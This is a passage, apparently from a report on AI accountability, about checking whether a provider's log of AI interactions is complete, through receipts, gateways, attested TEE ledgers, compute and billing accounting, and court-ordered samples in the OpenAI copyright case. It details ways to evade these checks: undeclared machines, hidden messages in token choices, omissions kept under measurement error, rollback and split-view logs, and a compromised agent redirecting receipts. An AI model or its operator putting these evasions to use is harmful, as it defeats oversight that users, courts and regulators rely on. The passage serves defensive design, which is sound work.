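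In Korman's case an entry existed but lacked the important part. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes missing entries from incomplete ones with two measures. Action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and record fidelity is whether the entries contain enough detail to reconstruct what happened. A log of Copilot requests could have had full coverage while a log of document accesses, built from the same entries, had gaps. Comparing only the number of entries would not reveal those gaps, so a gateway has to save enough about each request to check the entries' contents too.

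Suppose that 700 of the provider's 1,000 requests came through customers' gateways and 300 through its own chat app, and that two of the seven missing interactions were among the 700. The auditor would find two requests in the gateway records with no entry in the provider's log. Those two would refute a claim that the log was complete, if the customers could prove that the provider received them. The auditor would not find the other five in the gateway records, because they came through the chat app.

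A mismatch needs some investigation before anyone can call it misconduct:

| Result of the comparison | What the provider may have done | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway has a request that the log lacks | Omitted the interaction | The request never arrived, or the log's stated scope excludes it |
| The log has an entry that the gateway lacks | Invented the interaction | An employee used the company's account without going through the gateway |
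| Both have an entry, but the contents differ | Recorded a false answer | Another company's server changed the request or answer on the way |

In the first case, the provider could say that the customer made up the request. Zhao's model avoids this dispute by assuming that independent writers are accurate, but a customer who is suing the provider has a reason to invent evidence. A hash chain and timestamps on the gateway's records would show that the customer hadn't changed them since, but the records could have been false from the start. The gateway also needs the provider's signature on each answer, or the kind of signed acknowledgment that PeerReview uses. The gateway can enforce this by holding back unsigned answers.

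Receipts and gateway records each provide evidence the other lacks. The provider's signature on a receipt prevents the customer from inventing interactions. The gateway saves every request, including those for which the provider withheld a signature, and compares them all with the log, so individual employees don't have to check. A network fault could explain a few unsigned answers reported by one customer, but it is a poor explanation if gateway records from 50 unrelated customers show that signatures go missing mainly when answers are dangerous.

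The second record creates a privacy problem because it is another copy of everything a company's staff asked an AI model. Zhao recommends that it contain only the fields that the auditor's rule requires, with limits on access and on how long the company keeps it. If the auditor only needs to check that each request has an entry, the gateway could provide salted hashes instead of the text.

### Receipts from the services that agents call

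When an AI agent acts on the world, the services it uses can also keep the second record. An agent that books a flight has to contact an airline, and the airline knows what booking it received. In *Notarized Agents*, Juan Figuera proposes a protocol called Sello, in which such services sign receipts for the agent's owner, the person or company on whose behalf it acts:

1. The owner gives the agent an authorization token, a signed file that shows what it may do. The token contains a public key that anyone can use to encrypt messages to the owner.
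2. The agent presents the token when it calls a service. The service checks the token and then carries out or refuses the request.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
4. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's key, signs it with its own, and submits it to a public transparency log.
5. The owner later searches the log for receipts that carry the hash of the token. For each one, the owner checks the inclusion proof and the service's signature, and then decrypts the contents.

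Putting the owner's key in the token stops a compromised agent from making the receipts unreadable to the owner. If the agent told each service which key to use, it could supply a different one. The token's issuer signs the key along with the rest of the token, so changing the key makes the token invalid.

Sello also accounts for stolen service keys. A thief could sign false receipts and date them to before the theft. The owner therefore relies on the time the log added each receipt, which the thief can't backdate, and rejects any added after the service revoked its key.

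Receipts require little storage or computation. Each takes up 467 bytes, however large the request was, and a laptop took about 0.45 milliseconds to create one and 0.28 to verify it. Figuera estimates that an owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. These tests used a simulated log on the same machine, so they leave out the time it takes to submit a receipt over the internet. To avoid that delay, Figuera suggests that services answer the agent first and submit the receipt in the background. But if a service crashes after answering and before submitting the receipt, it will have carried out an action that the log doesn't show. Beshane found the same problem in providers' own logging software.

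The log's operator can see which service signed each receipt and the hash of the token, but not what the agent did. The owner has to trust the log to return every matching receipt. Services could also conspire with whoever runs the agent, and an action that involves no outside service produces no receipt.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a design that requires less of the services. A separate component holds the agent's credentials and must sign every call that uses them. It writes a record each time it signs or refuses a call, and each signed call includes the latest hash of its record chain. Each call therefore gives the service a checkpoint, and if anyone later deletes a record, the chain will no longer match the hashes that several outside companies hold. An administrator can still switch the component off, but it sends regular signed messages while it runs, so an interruption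 leaves a visible gap. Actions that need no credentials, such as editing a local file, are recorded only if the agent's own software reports them, and the component labels those entries accordingly.

This improves on Racioppi's proposed proxy, whose operator could remove records between one timestamp and the next. But the services hold only hashes, so they would have to compare these with the full record to find a deletion. With Sello, the services write the evidence themselves.

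Both designs help check an AI provider's log when the provider runs the agent. If the provider's agent sends an email and the provider leaves it out of the log, the mail service's receipt can expose the omission. The designs help much less with ordinary questions and answers, because the AI provider is the service that receives the call when a customer's software sends a question to a model. Under Sello, the provider would sign the receipt, which raises the same problem as receipts for users, since the provider could withhold it.

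Figuera writes that services have no reason to issue these receipts today and that "in 2026, that adoption is zero". The services would bear the cost, while the agents' owners would benefit. Figuera suggests three ways to change this. Regulators could require receipts, customers could pay more for services that issue them, or payment systems for AI agents could pay only those services that do. A payment rule would come closest to what browsers did for certificates, because a service that issued no receipt would not get paid.

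Zhao instead addresses the organizations that write standards. They could ask everyone who deploys an agent to name a second writer for each type of consequential action and to compare the two records routinely. The second writer could be a mail gateway for emails and the seller for an agent's purchases. It is hard to think of a second writer for an answer in the provider's own chat app, other than the person reading it.

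## The view that unlogged use must be made impossible or measurable

A computer has to produce every answer, which takes electricity, network capacity and time, even when nobody outside the provider keeps a second record. One approach is to run the model only on machines that can't release an answer before logging it. Another is to compare the log with something the provider would find hard to hide, such as its bills, its network traffic or the hours its chips were busy. Neither approach requires users to look up their conversations in the log.

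### A program that logs before it answers

Zhang writes that protecting the logging kernel from someone with full administrative access would require trusted hardware, remote attestation and outside anchoring. The trusted hardware is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a computer whose memory even the operating system can't read or change. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check which program started in the TEE.

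CORDE, a system that Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, built for AI agents, already works on the principle of logging first. It keeps a user's data inside a TEE and lets nothing go to the provider or a third party until a ledger in a second TEE has recorded the exact contents, the recipient and the reason. The agent's reply to its own user needs no entry. The design below, an illustration, extends the rule to replies:

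1. A reviewer reads the source code of the answering program, confirms that every answer has to pass through the logging step, and publishes the program's hash.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware hashes the program and its configuration. This hash is the measurement.
3. The user's software sends a fresh random number, and the hardware signs that number together with the measurement.
4. The user's software checks the signed report and opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected program.
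5. The model produces an answer. The program sends an entry to the ledger and waits for confirmation that the entry is permanently part of the log.
6. The program releases the answer. Without a confirmation, it releases nothing.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists the three checks behind step 4. The signature must trace back to the processor's manufacturer, the measurement must match the approved program, and the random number must be the one just sent, so that the provider can't replay an old report. A valid report shows only which program started, so the review in step 1 must establish whether that program is any good. Shiina and colleagues wrote a tool that looks for ways around the logging step and used it to check their agent code in under eight minutes. They still have to trust vLLM, the separate software that runs the model.

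This arrangement also fixes the problem with provider-assigned sequence numbers. In CORDE, the protected ledger numbers each user's records. When a user requests their records, the ledger signs the latest number together with a random number from the user. The user then checks that every record from 1 to the latest is there. If the ledger also signed a daily total in this way, it would report 1,000 interactions, and the provider could not publish 993 without contradicting the signed total.

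The answering program must also be tied to one ledger. Otherwise the provider could run two ledgers, log the answers in one and show auditors the other, and both would pass attestation because both run the approved software. In CORDE, each ledger creates its own key when it first starts, and the answering program reports the key of the ledger it logs to. Users check that the records they later receive are signed by the same ledger.

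Waiting for the ledger slows an agent only slightly. Shiina and colleagues ran 723 agent tasks with and without the ledger, which raised the average time by 0.44%, from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds. Each entry took about 43 milliseconds. The servers that received the agent's requests during these tasks counted 13,402, and each matched a ledger record. When the researchers deliberately made the ledger fail, the requests did not go out. One ledger running on three machines handled about 880 entries a second, enough for some 76 million a day.

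### Restarting from an old copy

A TEE loses what is in memory when the power goes off, so a program that needs its data after a restart has to save an encrypted copy on an ordinary disk, which the provider controls. *Chimera* (2026) describes a rollback attack, in which someone who controls the operating system gives the restarted program an old copy.

Suppose a ledger on a single machine saves its state after entry 993 and then logs seven more interactions. The provider cuts the power, restores the file from entry 993 and restarts the machine. The file is genuine and decrypts correctly, so the program resumes from there and will sign a total of 993. Attestation doesn't reveal the switch, because the measurement covers the program and its configuration, not the age of its data.

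The usual defense is to keep the latest state on several machines. CORDE's ledger uses Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), which commits an entry only once a majority of the machines have it. A machine that restarts gets the current state from the others, not from its own disk. If too many machines fail together, CORDE starts a new ledger with a new key instead of restoring a saved copy, and anyone who asks for the old records gets an error. The provider could therefore destroy the whole log and blame an accident, but it could not roll the log back to entry 993 undetected.

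### When the hardware itself fails

Copying the state to several machines helps only if the protected hardware on them works. *Pirateship* (Mishra, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers have extracted secrets from every major type of TEE. Such attacks are rare and take effort, but a single flaw can expose every machine of the same type. An attacker who breaks the hardware under an ordinary TEE-based ledger can create a second version of the entire log, and nobody will notice unless its users actively look for it.

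Pirateship, the ledger that Mishra and colleagues designed, limits this damage by confirming each entry twice. It first commits the entry quickly, assuming that machines may crash but never send false messages. The machines then vote again in the background under stricter rules that tolerate false messages from some of them. This second confirmation stays within a fixed distance of the first, so an attack can affect only the most recent entries. Someone with a sensitive entry can wait for both confirmations.

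The ledger groups its machines into platforms, sets of machines that one attack could compromise together. It needs at least

N ≥ 2(c + f_live) + f_safe + 1

machines, where c is the number that may crash, f_safe is the number that may lie without corrupting the record, and f_live is the number that may lie without stopping the service. With one machine on each platform and no crashes, two machines keep the record consistent if one platform is compromised, and four also keep the service running. In tests, Pirateship committed entries about as fast as CCF.

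Mishra and colleagues leave it to the operator to decide which platforms are independent. They note that some operators might treat two clouds with the same hardware as independent, perhaps because an attack requires physical access. That reasoning fails when the operator is the suspect, because a provider with its own data centers has physical access to all its machines. The platforms would then have to belong to different organizations.

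Even then, Pirateship protects only the ledger. If the provider can break the hardware that runs the model, it may be able to forge an attestation report and run a changed program that answers without logging. The seven missing interactions would never reach the ledger, so voting among its machines could not recover them. Hardware protection therefore works better against an outside hacker or a dishonest employee without access to the machines than against the company that owns them.

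In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways of overseeing AI systems in use and estimates that attested answers are two to three years away. The necessary hardware is already on sale, but none of the four providers whose documentation Ansari examined in May 2026 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) offered attestation through its model API. Microsoft sells a confidential service of this kind, and Shiina and colleagues cite similar work at OpenAI and Anthropic. Ansari rates none of the 20 methods adequate against a provider with the resources of a state.

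### Machines that nobody declared

A provider could run 50 attested machines, show all of them to an auditor, and use a fifty-first to answer requests it didn't want logged. The reports from the 50 would all be genuine, but each covers only the machine that signed it, so the auditor couldn't use them to determine how many machines the provider runs.

Users' software can narrow this gap by refusing to connect to any machine without a valid report, much as browsers refuse unlogged certificates. Users have a better reason to insist on a valid report than on logging, because the report also shows that the provider can't secretly read their conversations. The earlier obstacles remain, though, because the provider usually writes that software, and a person who wants dangerous instructions may accept them from any machine.

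Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat hidden data centers as a separate problem from undeclared use of known ones. To find hidden data centers, they suggest whistleblower programs, staff interviews and intelligence work, supplemented by satellite images. They are considering projects that use thousands of chips for months, but hiding conversations takes far less computing power. One of the studies below assumes that a single chip can produce 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that rate, one undeclared chip could write about 345,000 answers of 500 tokens in a day.

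### Matching the log to the bill

Many business customers pay by the token, so their bills are another record of what the model did. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng et al., November 2026) proposes a way to verify such bills. It deals with services in which a broker passes an agent's requests to one of several model providers. A bill from such a service might charge for one call twice and leave out another.

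The broker and the provider both sign a handoff for each call that the provider accepts, and each call has its own identifier. An auditor then compares the handoffs with the receipts behind the bill. If N(c) is the number of receipts for call c, the auditor requires

N(c) = 1 if there is a valid signed handoff for c, and N(c) = 0 otherwise.

The auditor also checks the token counts and recalculates the total. Anyone who has kept a handoff can send it straight to the auditor, so the broker can't hide a call by removing its receipt.

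Du and colleagues prove that a bill that passes the audit is correct relative to the signed evidence, except with negligible probability. In tests, the auditor rejected all 1,600 fraudulent submissions, and throughput across five models was between 94.4% and 107.4% of normal. The proof doesn't cover calls that left no signed evidence. If the broker and the provider handle a request without a handoff, it appears in neither the evidence nor the bill, and the audit still passes. User receipts have the same limit, because they can't expose an interaction if the provider never issued a receipt for it.

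Billing gives a provider a financial reason to record every request, because it normally wants payment for each one. If customers' invoices cover 1,000 requests and the log has 993, the provider has to explain the difference. But it would lose almost no money by leaving seven short answers off the invoices, and customers rarely complain about being undercharged. Free chats and flat-rate subscriptions don't produce a charge for each request. Ansari rates token accounting as ready for use because all four providers already report token counts for each request, but the providers produce those counts themselves.

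### Recording what crosses the wire

An answer has to leave the data center to reach a user. Dai and colleagues used this kind of bottleneck on a small scale when they cut off an agent's network access except through their proxy. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose doing it for a whole data center, mainly to verify international agreements on AI:

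1. Devices on every cable between the data center and the outside world hash all the data that passes in either direction.
2. The auditor receives only the hashes. The provider has to keep the data behind them.
3. The auditor later picks hashes at random and demands the matching data.
4. A separate, secure facility examines the data and reruns the computation, without showing the contents to the auditor.

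Applied to the provider's log, this would mean that the provider had to explain every hash with either a log entry or some other label, such as a software update. Seven unlogged answers would leave seven unexplained stretches of traffic unless the provider labeled them falsely. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random challenges find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Random challenges detect habitual omission much more reliably than a handful of cases. With 3,200 challenges, an auditor has a 96% chance of catching a provider that misreports 0.1% of its records, but only about a 2% chance of finding any of seven false labels among a million.

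The provider could also hide one answer inside another. A model can often choose between several suitable words, and a pattern in those choices can carry a secret message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could still get through after the rerun, because reruns usually tolerate small numerical differences. For 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each, that comes to 40 megabits a second, enough for 2,500 hidden answers of 2,000 characters (about 16,000 bits) each. This worst case assumes that every chip is fully busy and that the provider controls all the output. The recipients would also need software to decode the messages.

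Nobody has yet tested the complete design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The design assumes that inspectors guard the building against hidden cables and radio links, and it doesn't cover computers outside it.

### Recomputing logged answers

A more exact rerun would leave less room for hidden messages. AI chips add many numbers in parallel and round at each step, so adding them in a different order gives slightly different results. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that these differences usually aren't random. Repeated runs with the same chip model, software, model weights and settings matched to the last bit, except when certain operations added numbers in an unpredictable order. Current software now rarely uses those operations.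 Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the results of several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor.

One of the conditions that must match is batch size, which can help an auditor detect omissions. Chips usually process several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the rounding. Suppose the provider runs eight requests together but logs only seven. An auditor who recomputes those seven together may get slightly different numbers from those the provider recorded, which would be evidence of the missing request.

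The provider could easily avoid this trace, though, by processing the hidden requests in a separate batch or by using software that gives the same result for any batch size. CORDE uses such a setting to stop one user's requests from affecting another's results, which also removes the trace. Even when the provider does neither, the trace may be missed, because some neighboring batch sizes, such as four and five, occasionally gave identical results in Cankaya's tests. The text alone may not change either, so the provider would have to record the probabilities that the model calculated.

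### How much an error in computing time can hide

The last comparison, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting, is between the computing time the logged requests should have needed and the time the chips were busy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the goal as showing that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. An unexplained few percent may well be too little for a large secret training run, but it could still leave room for unlogged conversations, because each takes only a fraction of a second.

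Let M be the measured computing time, L the time that the logged requests explain, ε the relative error of the measurement, and c the computing time of a short conversation. The true total could be as high as (1 + ε)M, so the largest number of conversations that could be missing is

N_max = ((1 + ε)M − L) / c.

If a provider has 1,000 chips that are busy all day, M is 86.4 million chip-seconds. At the 2,000 tokens a second that Cankaya and colleagues assume, a 500-token answer takes 0.25 chip-seconds, not counting the time to read the question. If the logged requests account for 97% of the measured time and the error is 5%, up to 8% of M is unaccounted for. That is 6.9 million chip-seconds, enough for 27.6 million answers of that length in one day.

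The same measurements also fit a log with nothing missing, because the true total could be as low as 95% of M, less than the log explains. They prove that some computing went unlogged only if

L < (1 − ε)M.

A provider that knows the measurement error is 5% could keep its omissions just below that level and hide about 17 million conversations a day without contradicting the measurements.

A more accurate measurement helps, but only down to the share that the log leaves unexplained. The middle column below applies the formula to the provider with 993 entries, assuming that all 1,000 conversations took equally long and that the measured time is correct.

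| Measurement error | Most that could be missing, 993 entries logged | Most that could be missing, 1,000 chips, 97% explained |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57 | 27.6 million |
| 1% | 17 | 13.8 million |
| 0.1% | 8 | 10.7 million |

The auditor would need an error below 0.7% to prove that anything is missing from the log of 993 entries. Even then, the extra time might have gone to something the log isn't meant to cover, such as tests by the provider's own staff.

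An error of 5% may be optimistic, because the auditor has to calculate L and can't measure it directly. One of the formulas that Baker and colleagues give is

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization),

where utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that the work really achieves. It ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the software. Suppose an auditor assumes 40% and the provider's engineers reach 44%. Work that seems to fill 100 chip-hours then takes only 91, and the provider has nine left for unlogged requests. If the auditor assumes a higher figure to be safe, an honest provider with less efficient software can't explain all of its hours. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating what is achievable in practice and helping providers to reach it.

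Electrical measurements can help show what kind of work a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one AI chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A statistical model learned only the patterns of permitted work (generating text, reading prompts and standing idle). It then detected all 188 periods of secret training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The tests used a small AI model, and an operator who ran training while the verifier recorded the permitted patterns could prevent the monitor from detecting training later.

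The sensor can't find the seven missing conversations on a busy machine, because an unlogged conversation draws current just as a logged one does. It might detect a machine that answers requests while the provider declares it idle. When a version of Kimpson's monitor was trained only on text generation, its alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle time, so idling and text generation are easy to tell apart.

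## The view that a complete log should not be required

Receipts, gateways and protected ledgers all add to the records someone keeps about each conversation, and this is a serious argument against requiring them. People tell chatbots about symptoms, debts, affairs and trouble at work, and ask things they would hesitate to ask a doctor or a lawyer. A complete log would have to include all of it, because a provider could use an exemption for sensitive conversations to hide others.

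European law favors keeping less data than a complete log would hold. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets an organization process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and keep them only as long as that purpose requires. It also gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions. One exception covers data that another law requires the organization to keep, so legislators could order complete logging, but they would have to justify it as proportionate. Some business customers also have contracts that forbid the provider to store their prompts and answers once it has responded.

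A large store of conversations is also useful to thieves, litigants and governments. A thief has to break in only once, and litigants and governments can ask a court for whatever exists. The court could order Bradley Heppner to hand over the notes he drafted with Claude only because copies still existed. People who expect a permanent record may also stop asking about an addiction or a violent partner. These risks affect everyone with an account, while the benefit in the running example is seven conversations that a researcher would otherwise miss. Finding those seven could justify the risks if they contain instructions for a weapon, but not if the service mostly helps people write cover letters.

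### An order to keep what users deleted

These objections came before a court in the copyright suits against OpenAI. The Authors Guild and The New York Times sued in late 2023, and in April 2025 a dozen similar cases went to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The news publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it had reproduced their articles.

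In January 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in the case, refused the publishers' request for "wholesale preservation" but asked why OpenAI couldn't segregate or anonymize the chats that users had told it to delete. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do so without a court order. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May therefore required OpenAI to keep and segregate all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

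OpenAI appealed to Stein and lost. *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that in June he called it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they have been using the model to infringe copyright. If he is right, the surviving chats will understate infringement. The provider's log, with seven interactions missing, may likewise understate dangerous use, since someone who has obtained dangerous instructions has more reason than most to delete the chat.

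OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved (*Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*, U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). OpenAI must still keep the data it had already segregated, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It must also continue to preserve the logs of accounts linked to dozens of web domains that the publishers named.

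### The sample of 20 million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read the logs. They first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. They later asked for 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI argued for 20 million because of the technical burden, and the publishers accepted that as a first step. OpenAI then proposed to search those 20 million for terms related to the plaintiffs' works and hand over only the matches.

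In a letter that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI objected that a court would not let someone suing Google read the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users. OpenAI's 24 November *Memorandum of Law* (2025) stated that more than 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones. It also stated that the publishers conceded this figure. The publishers, who file together as News Plaintiffs (2025), called the privacy concern "a pretext" for withholding evidence.

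Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), she found three safeguards sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting how the parties could use the material. Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery* explains that Stein considered users' privacy interest weaker than that of people whose phone calls the government had wiretapped, because users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily. He also did not think the court had to choose the least burdensome method.

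OpenAI's narrower search would have protected far more people. But the accused party's own search tool would have determined which conversations counted, and a list of matches alone doesn't show how common they are. Microsoft, a defendant in the same litigation, handed over 8.2 million conversations from its Copilot assistant and reported that 59,545 of them, about 0.7%, shared at least 16 words with the plaintiffs' news content, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*. Microsoft could use the low rate in its defense only because the total was known.

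### What the sample left out

The law firm Anderson Kill points out that the ordered sample did not include temporary or deleted chats. Ars Technica's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* reports that the publishers consider those chats the most likely to show infringement and have asked for a full account of them.

In a motion filed in July 2026, News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI for the way it had handled the logs. They allege that OpenAI:

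- destroyed billions of ChatGPT conversations after the Times sued, and went on deleting after the May 2025 order
- replaced more than a million conversations in the chosen sample because it had deleted the originals
- replaced another 731,402 because of a "processing error"
- delivered the sample in December 2025 with 19 billion redactions, more than a thousand per conversation.

These are one side's allegations, but some of Judge Wang's remarks support them. She called the redacted data "unusable" at a hearing in January, and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions that month. In February she described compliance with her May order as an "ongoing issue".

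Replacing deleted conversations with surviving ones can bias a sample unless users delete at random. Suppose users of the provider in the running example delete 50 of the day's 1,000 conversations, including five of the seven failures. The true failure rate is 0.7%, but the rate among the 950 surviving conversations is 0.2%. A sample topped up from the survivors will tend toward the lower figure, however large the sample is. The publishers allege a bias of this kind, arguing that the substitutions left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched their articles from the web while answering.

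OpenAI responded in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The company said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American litigation.

Wang has meanwhile ordered more disclosure. In March 2026 she told OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, and put off deciding an earlier request for sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Both sides asked Stein in September to decide the fair-use question without a trial, and he had not ruled by 11 November. OpenAI's timeline of the case, which runs to 30 October, lists no ruling on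 the July motion, though a company might leave out a ruling against itself.

### Disputes over one person's chats

Similar disputes arise over single accounts. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son had killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had declined to provide the son's full chat history. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it would review the filings, but this response did not address the allegation. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the company itself complained in November 2025 that the family had quoted selected portions of the chats without the necessary context, and said it had submitted the transcripts to the court under seal.

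The chained receipts described earlier would let a court check for missing exchanges in either case. They would not expose anyone else's conversations, so they are easier to defend on privacy grounds than a log of all users. But the family would need the latest receipt, which after a death may be on a locked phone.

### Deleting the text but keeping the entry

Most of the privacy objections concern the text of conversations, which isn't needed to count them. If the log entries are salted hashes, the provider can erase a conversation and its salt without changing the tree, much as VCT's deletion markers allow within an account. This also works for customers who pay to have nothing retained, since the provider can log the hash, return a receipt and keep nothing else. Only the customer could then prove which conversation the entry stands for.

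An auditor pays for this in certainty about content. Suppose the provider logs all 1,000 interactions and users later delete 100. If a researcher opens the other 900 and finds f failures, the true number F satisfies

f ≤ F ≤ f + 100.

If the researcher found none, the failure rate could be anywhere between zero and 10%. That tells the researcher more than the log of 993 entries, which gives no upper limit, but the range is too wide to be reassuring.

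A dishonest provider could also erase the seven damaging conversations itself and claim that the users had asked it to. To rule this out, the log would need a deletion request signed with a key that only the user controls. Requiring a signed request would not preserve the evidence if the users really did want it deleted.

One way to narrow the range is to inspect conversations before they are deleted. OpenAI keeps chats for 30 days after marking them for deletion, according to a company statement that News Plaintiffs quote. During such a period, an auditor with legal authority could choose entries at random, read them in a secure room and record only whether each was a failure. The provider would then delete everything on schedule. But a stranger would read conversations that some users had tried to delete, and nobody could check the text years later for something the auditor hadn't considered.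 The auditor also couldn't inspect the conversations of customers with no-retention contracts.

### What the remaining data reveal

Hashing a log entry hides the text of the interaction but not details such as when it took place. If the log gives the time of each entry to the second, someone who knows that a colleague opened the chatbot at 2:14 a.m. may be able to find the colleague's entries and see that the session lasted an hour. If each entry also has an account number, one such match identifies all the colleague's other entries, which show how often they returned and when they stopped using the service.

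The provider could publish each day's hashes in one batch, in random order, without times or account numbers. Users could still look for their own hashes. Outsiders would learn little beyond the daily total, but they could no longer notice if gaps cluster around one customer or one hour of the night.

Whether the hashes themselves count as personal data depends on who can link them to a person. The Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's joint body of national privacy regulators, concluded in 2014 that hashing is pseudonymization, not anonymization, so hashed data normally remain personal data. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, took the same general approach to hashes in its 2025 guidelines on blockchains. In September 2025, however, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymized data need not be personal data for every holder. It matters whether the holder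 can realistically identify the person.

On that reasoning, a hash is personal data in the provider's hands as long as the provider keeps the text, the salt or a link to the account. A researcher who receives only salted hashes, and has no realistic way to obtain the rest, can fairly argue that they are not personal data. The provider has a stronger case for the same argument once it has erased everything but the hash, although the user may still have a copy and a precise timestamp could restore the link. If the hash is still personal data, the right to erasure could extend to its entry in the append-only log, and removing that entry would break the tree.

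### What other legal tools can show

People who oppose requiring complete logs can point to other ways of holding a provider to account, such as a court-ordered sample. A sample can measure how often something happens in the conversations a provider has kept, though it can't reveal a conversation the provider never stored. The replacements in the ChatGPT sample were detectable because the parties had already chosen which conversations OpenAI had to produce. A hash tree would strengthen this check, because a court could choose positions in the tree and any substituted conversation would fail to match the hash at its position. The provider would have to publish the tree before anyone chose the sample, but it would not have to keep every conversation.

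Inspectors with powers like those of the EU's AI Office could compare the log with the web server's records or billing data, and read the logging software to see whether it skips anything. A mismatch between records can reveal missing entries, and a filter in the code can show that the provider omits some interactions as a policy. Matching records are weaker evidence that the log is complete, because the provider controls all the systems and may have prepared for the inspection.

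The copyright case shows how much an inspection can depend on the party being inspected. The publishers examined OpenAI's training data on OpenAI's machines. They reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and later said that OpenAI's engineers had erased their search results. OpenAI replied that a change the Times had requested wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that no data were lost.

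The News Plaintiffs say sworn testimony was more productive. By their account, only the second questioning of an OpenAI witness, in April 2026, established that a dataset they had requested contained 78 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI had argued in an earlier filing that the conversations were copies from the same body of data as the sample, not a new source. If outsiders know whom to question, testimony under oath can reveal records they did not know about.

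Penalties can discourage omissions, but they don't reveal them. The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to find that proper logs would have shown substantial copying of their articles. That finding would remove the benefit of losing the evidence. US federal courts reserve the harshest measures for lost electronic records, such as telling a jury to assume that the records were unfavorable, for parties that meant to deprive their opponents of the evidence. They generally don't punish routine deletion that happened before anyone had a duty to preserve the records. A provider that never logged the seven interactions would face a penalty only if someone first found out about them.

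An employee may be the most likely person to do that. Someone who has seen a filter that excludes damaging answers from the log can report that the omission was deliberate, which comparing records cannot establish on its own. The EU AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. But an employee may know that the filter exists without knowing how many conversations it removed, and nobody may have noticed entries lost to a software fault. The absence of staff reports is also weak evidence that a log is complete, particularly where only two or three engineers have access to the logging code.

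## Whether the log shows everyone the same entries, and all of them

Most of the checks described so far depend on there being only one log. But users and auditors see only what the provider's server sends them, and it can send different versions of the log to different people, which is called a split view. Suppose the provider wants to hide seven users' conversations from a researcher, and all seven users hold receipts and ask for inclusion proofs. The provider could build one tree with all 1,000 interactions for those users and another with only 993 for the researcher. The users would find their conversations, the researcher would find no failures, and nobody would have a reason to complain.

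### Two trees that both verify

A smaller log shows why the usual proofs don't catch this. At noon, the log holds two conversations with leaf hashes A and B, and everyone receives the same signed tree head with root R₂. Two more conversations, C and D, follow in the afternoon. The provider wants to hide C from the auditor, so in the evening it signs two different tree heads:

```
  Shown to C's user              Shown to the auditor

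         R₄                             R₃
       /    \                         /    \
     R₂      N                      R₂      D
    /  \    /  \                   /  \
   A    B  C    D                 A    B
```

With N = H(0x01 ‖ C ‖ D), the two roots are

R₄ = H(0x01 ‖ R₂ ‖ N)

R₃ = H(0x01 ‖ R₂ ‖ D).

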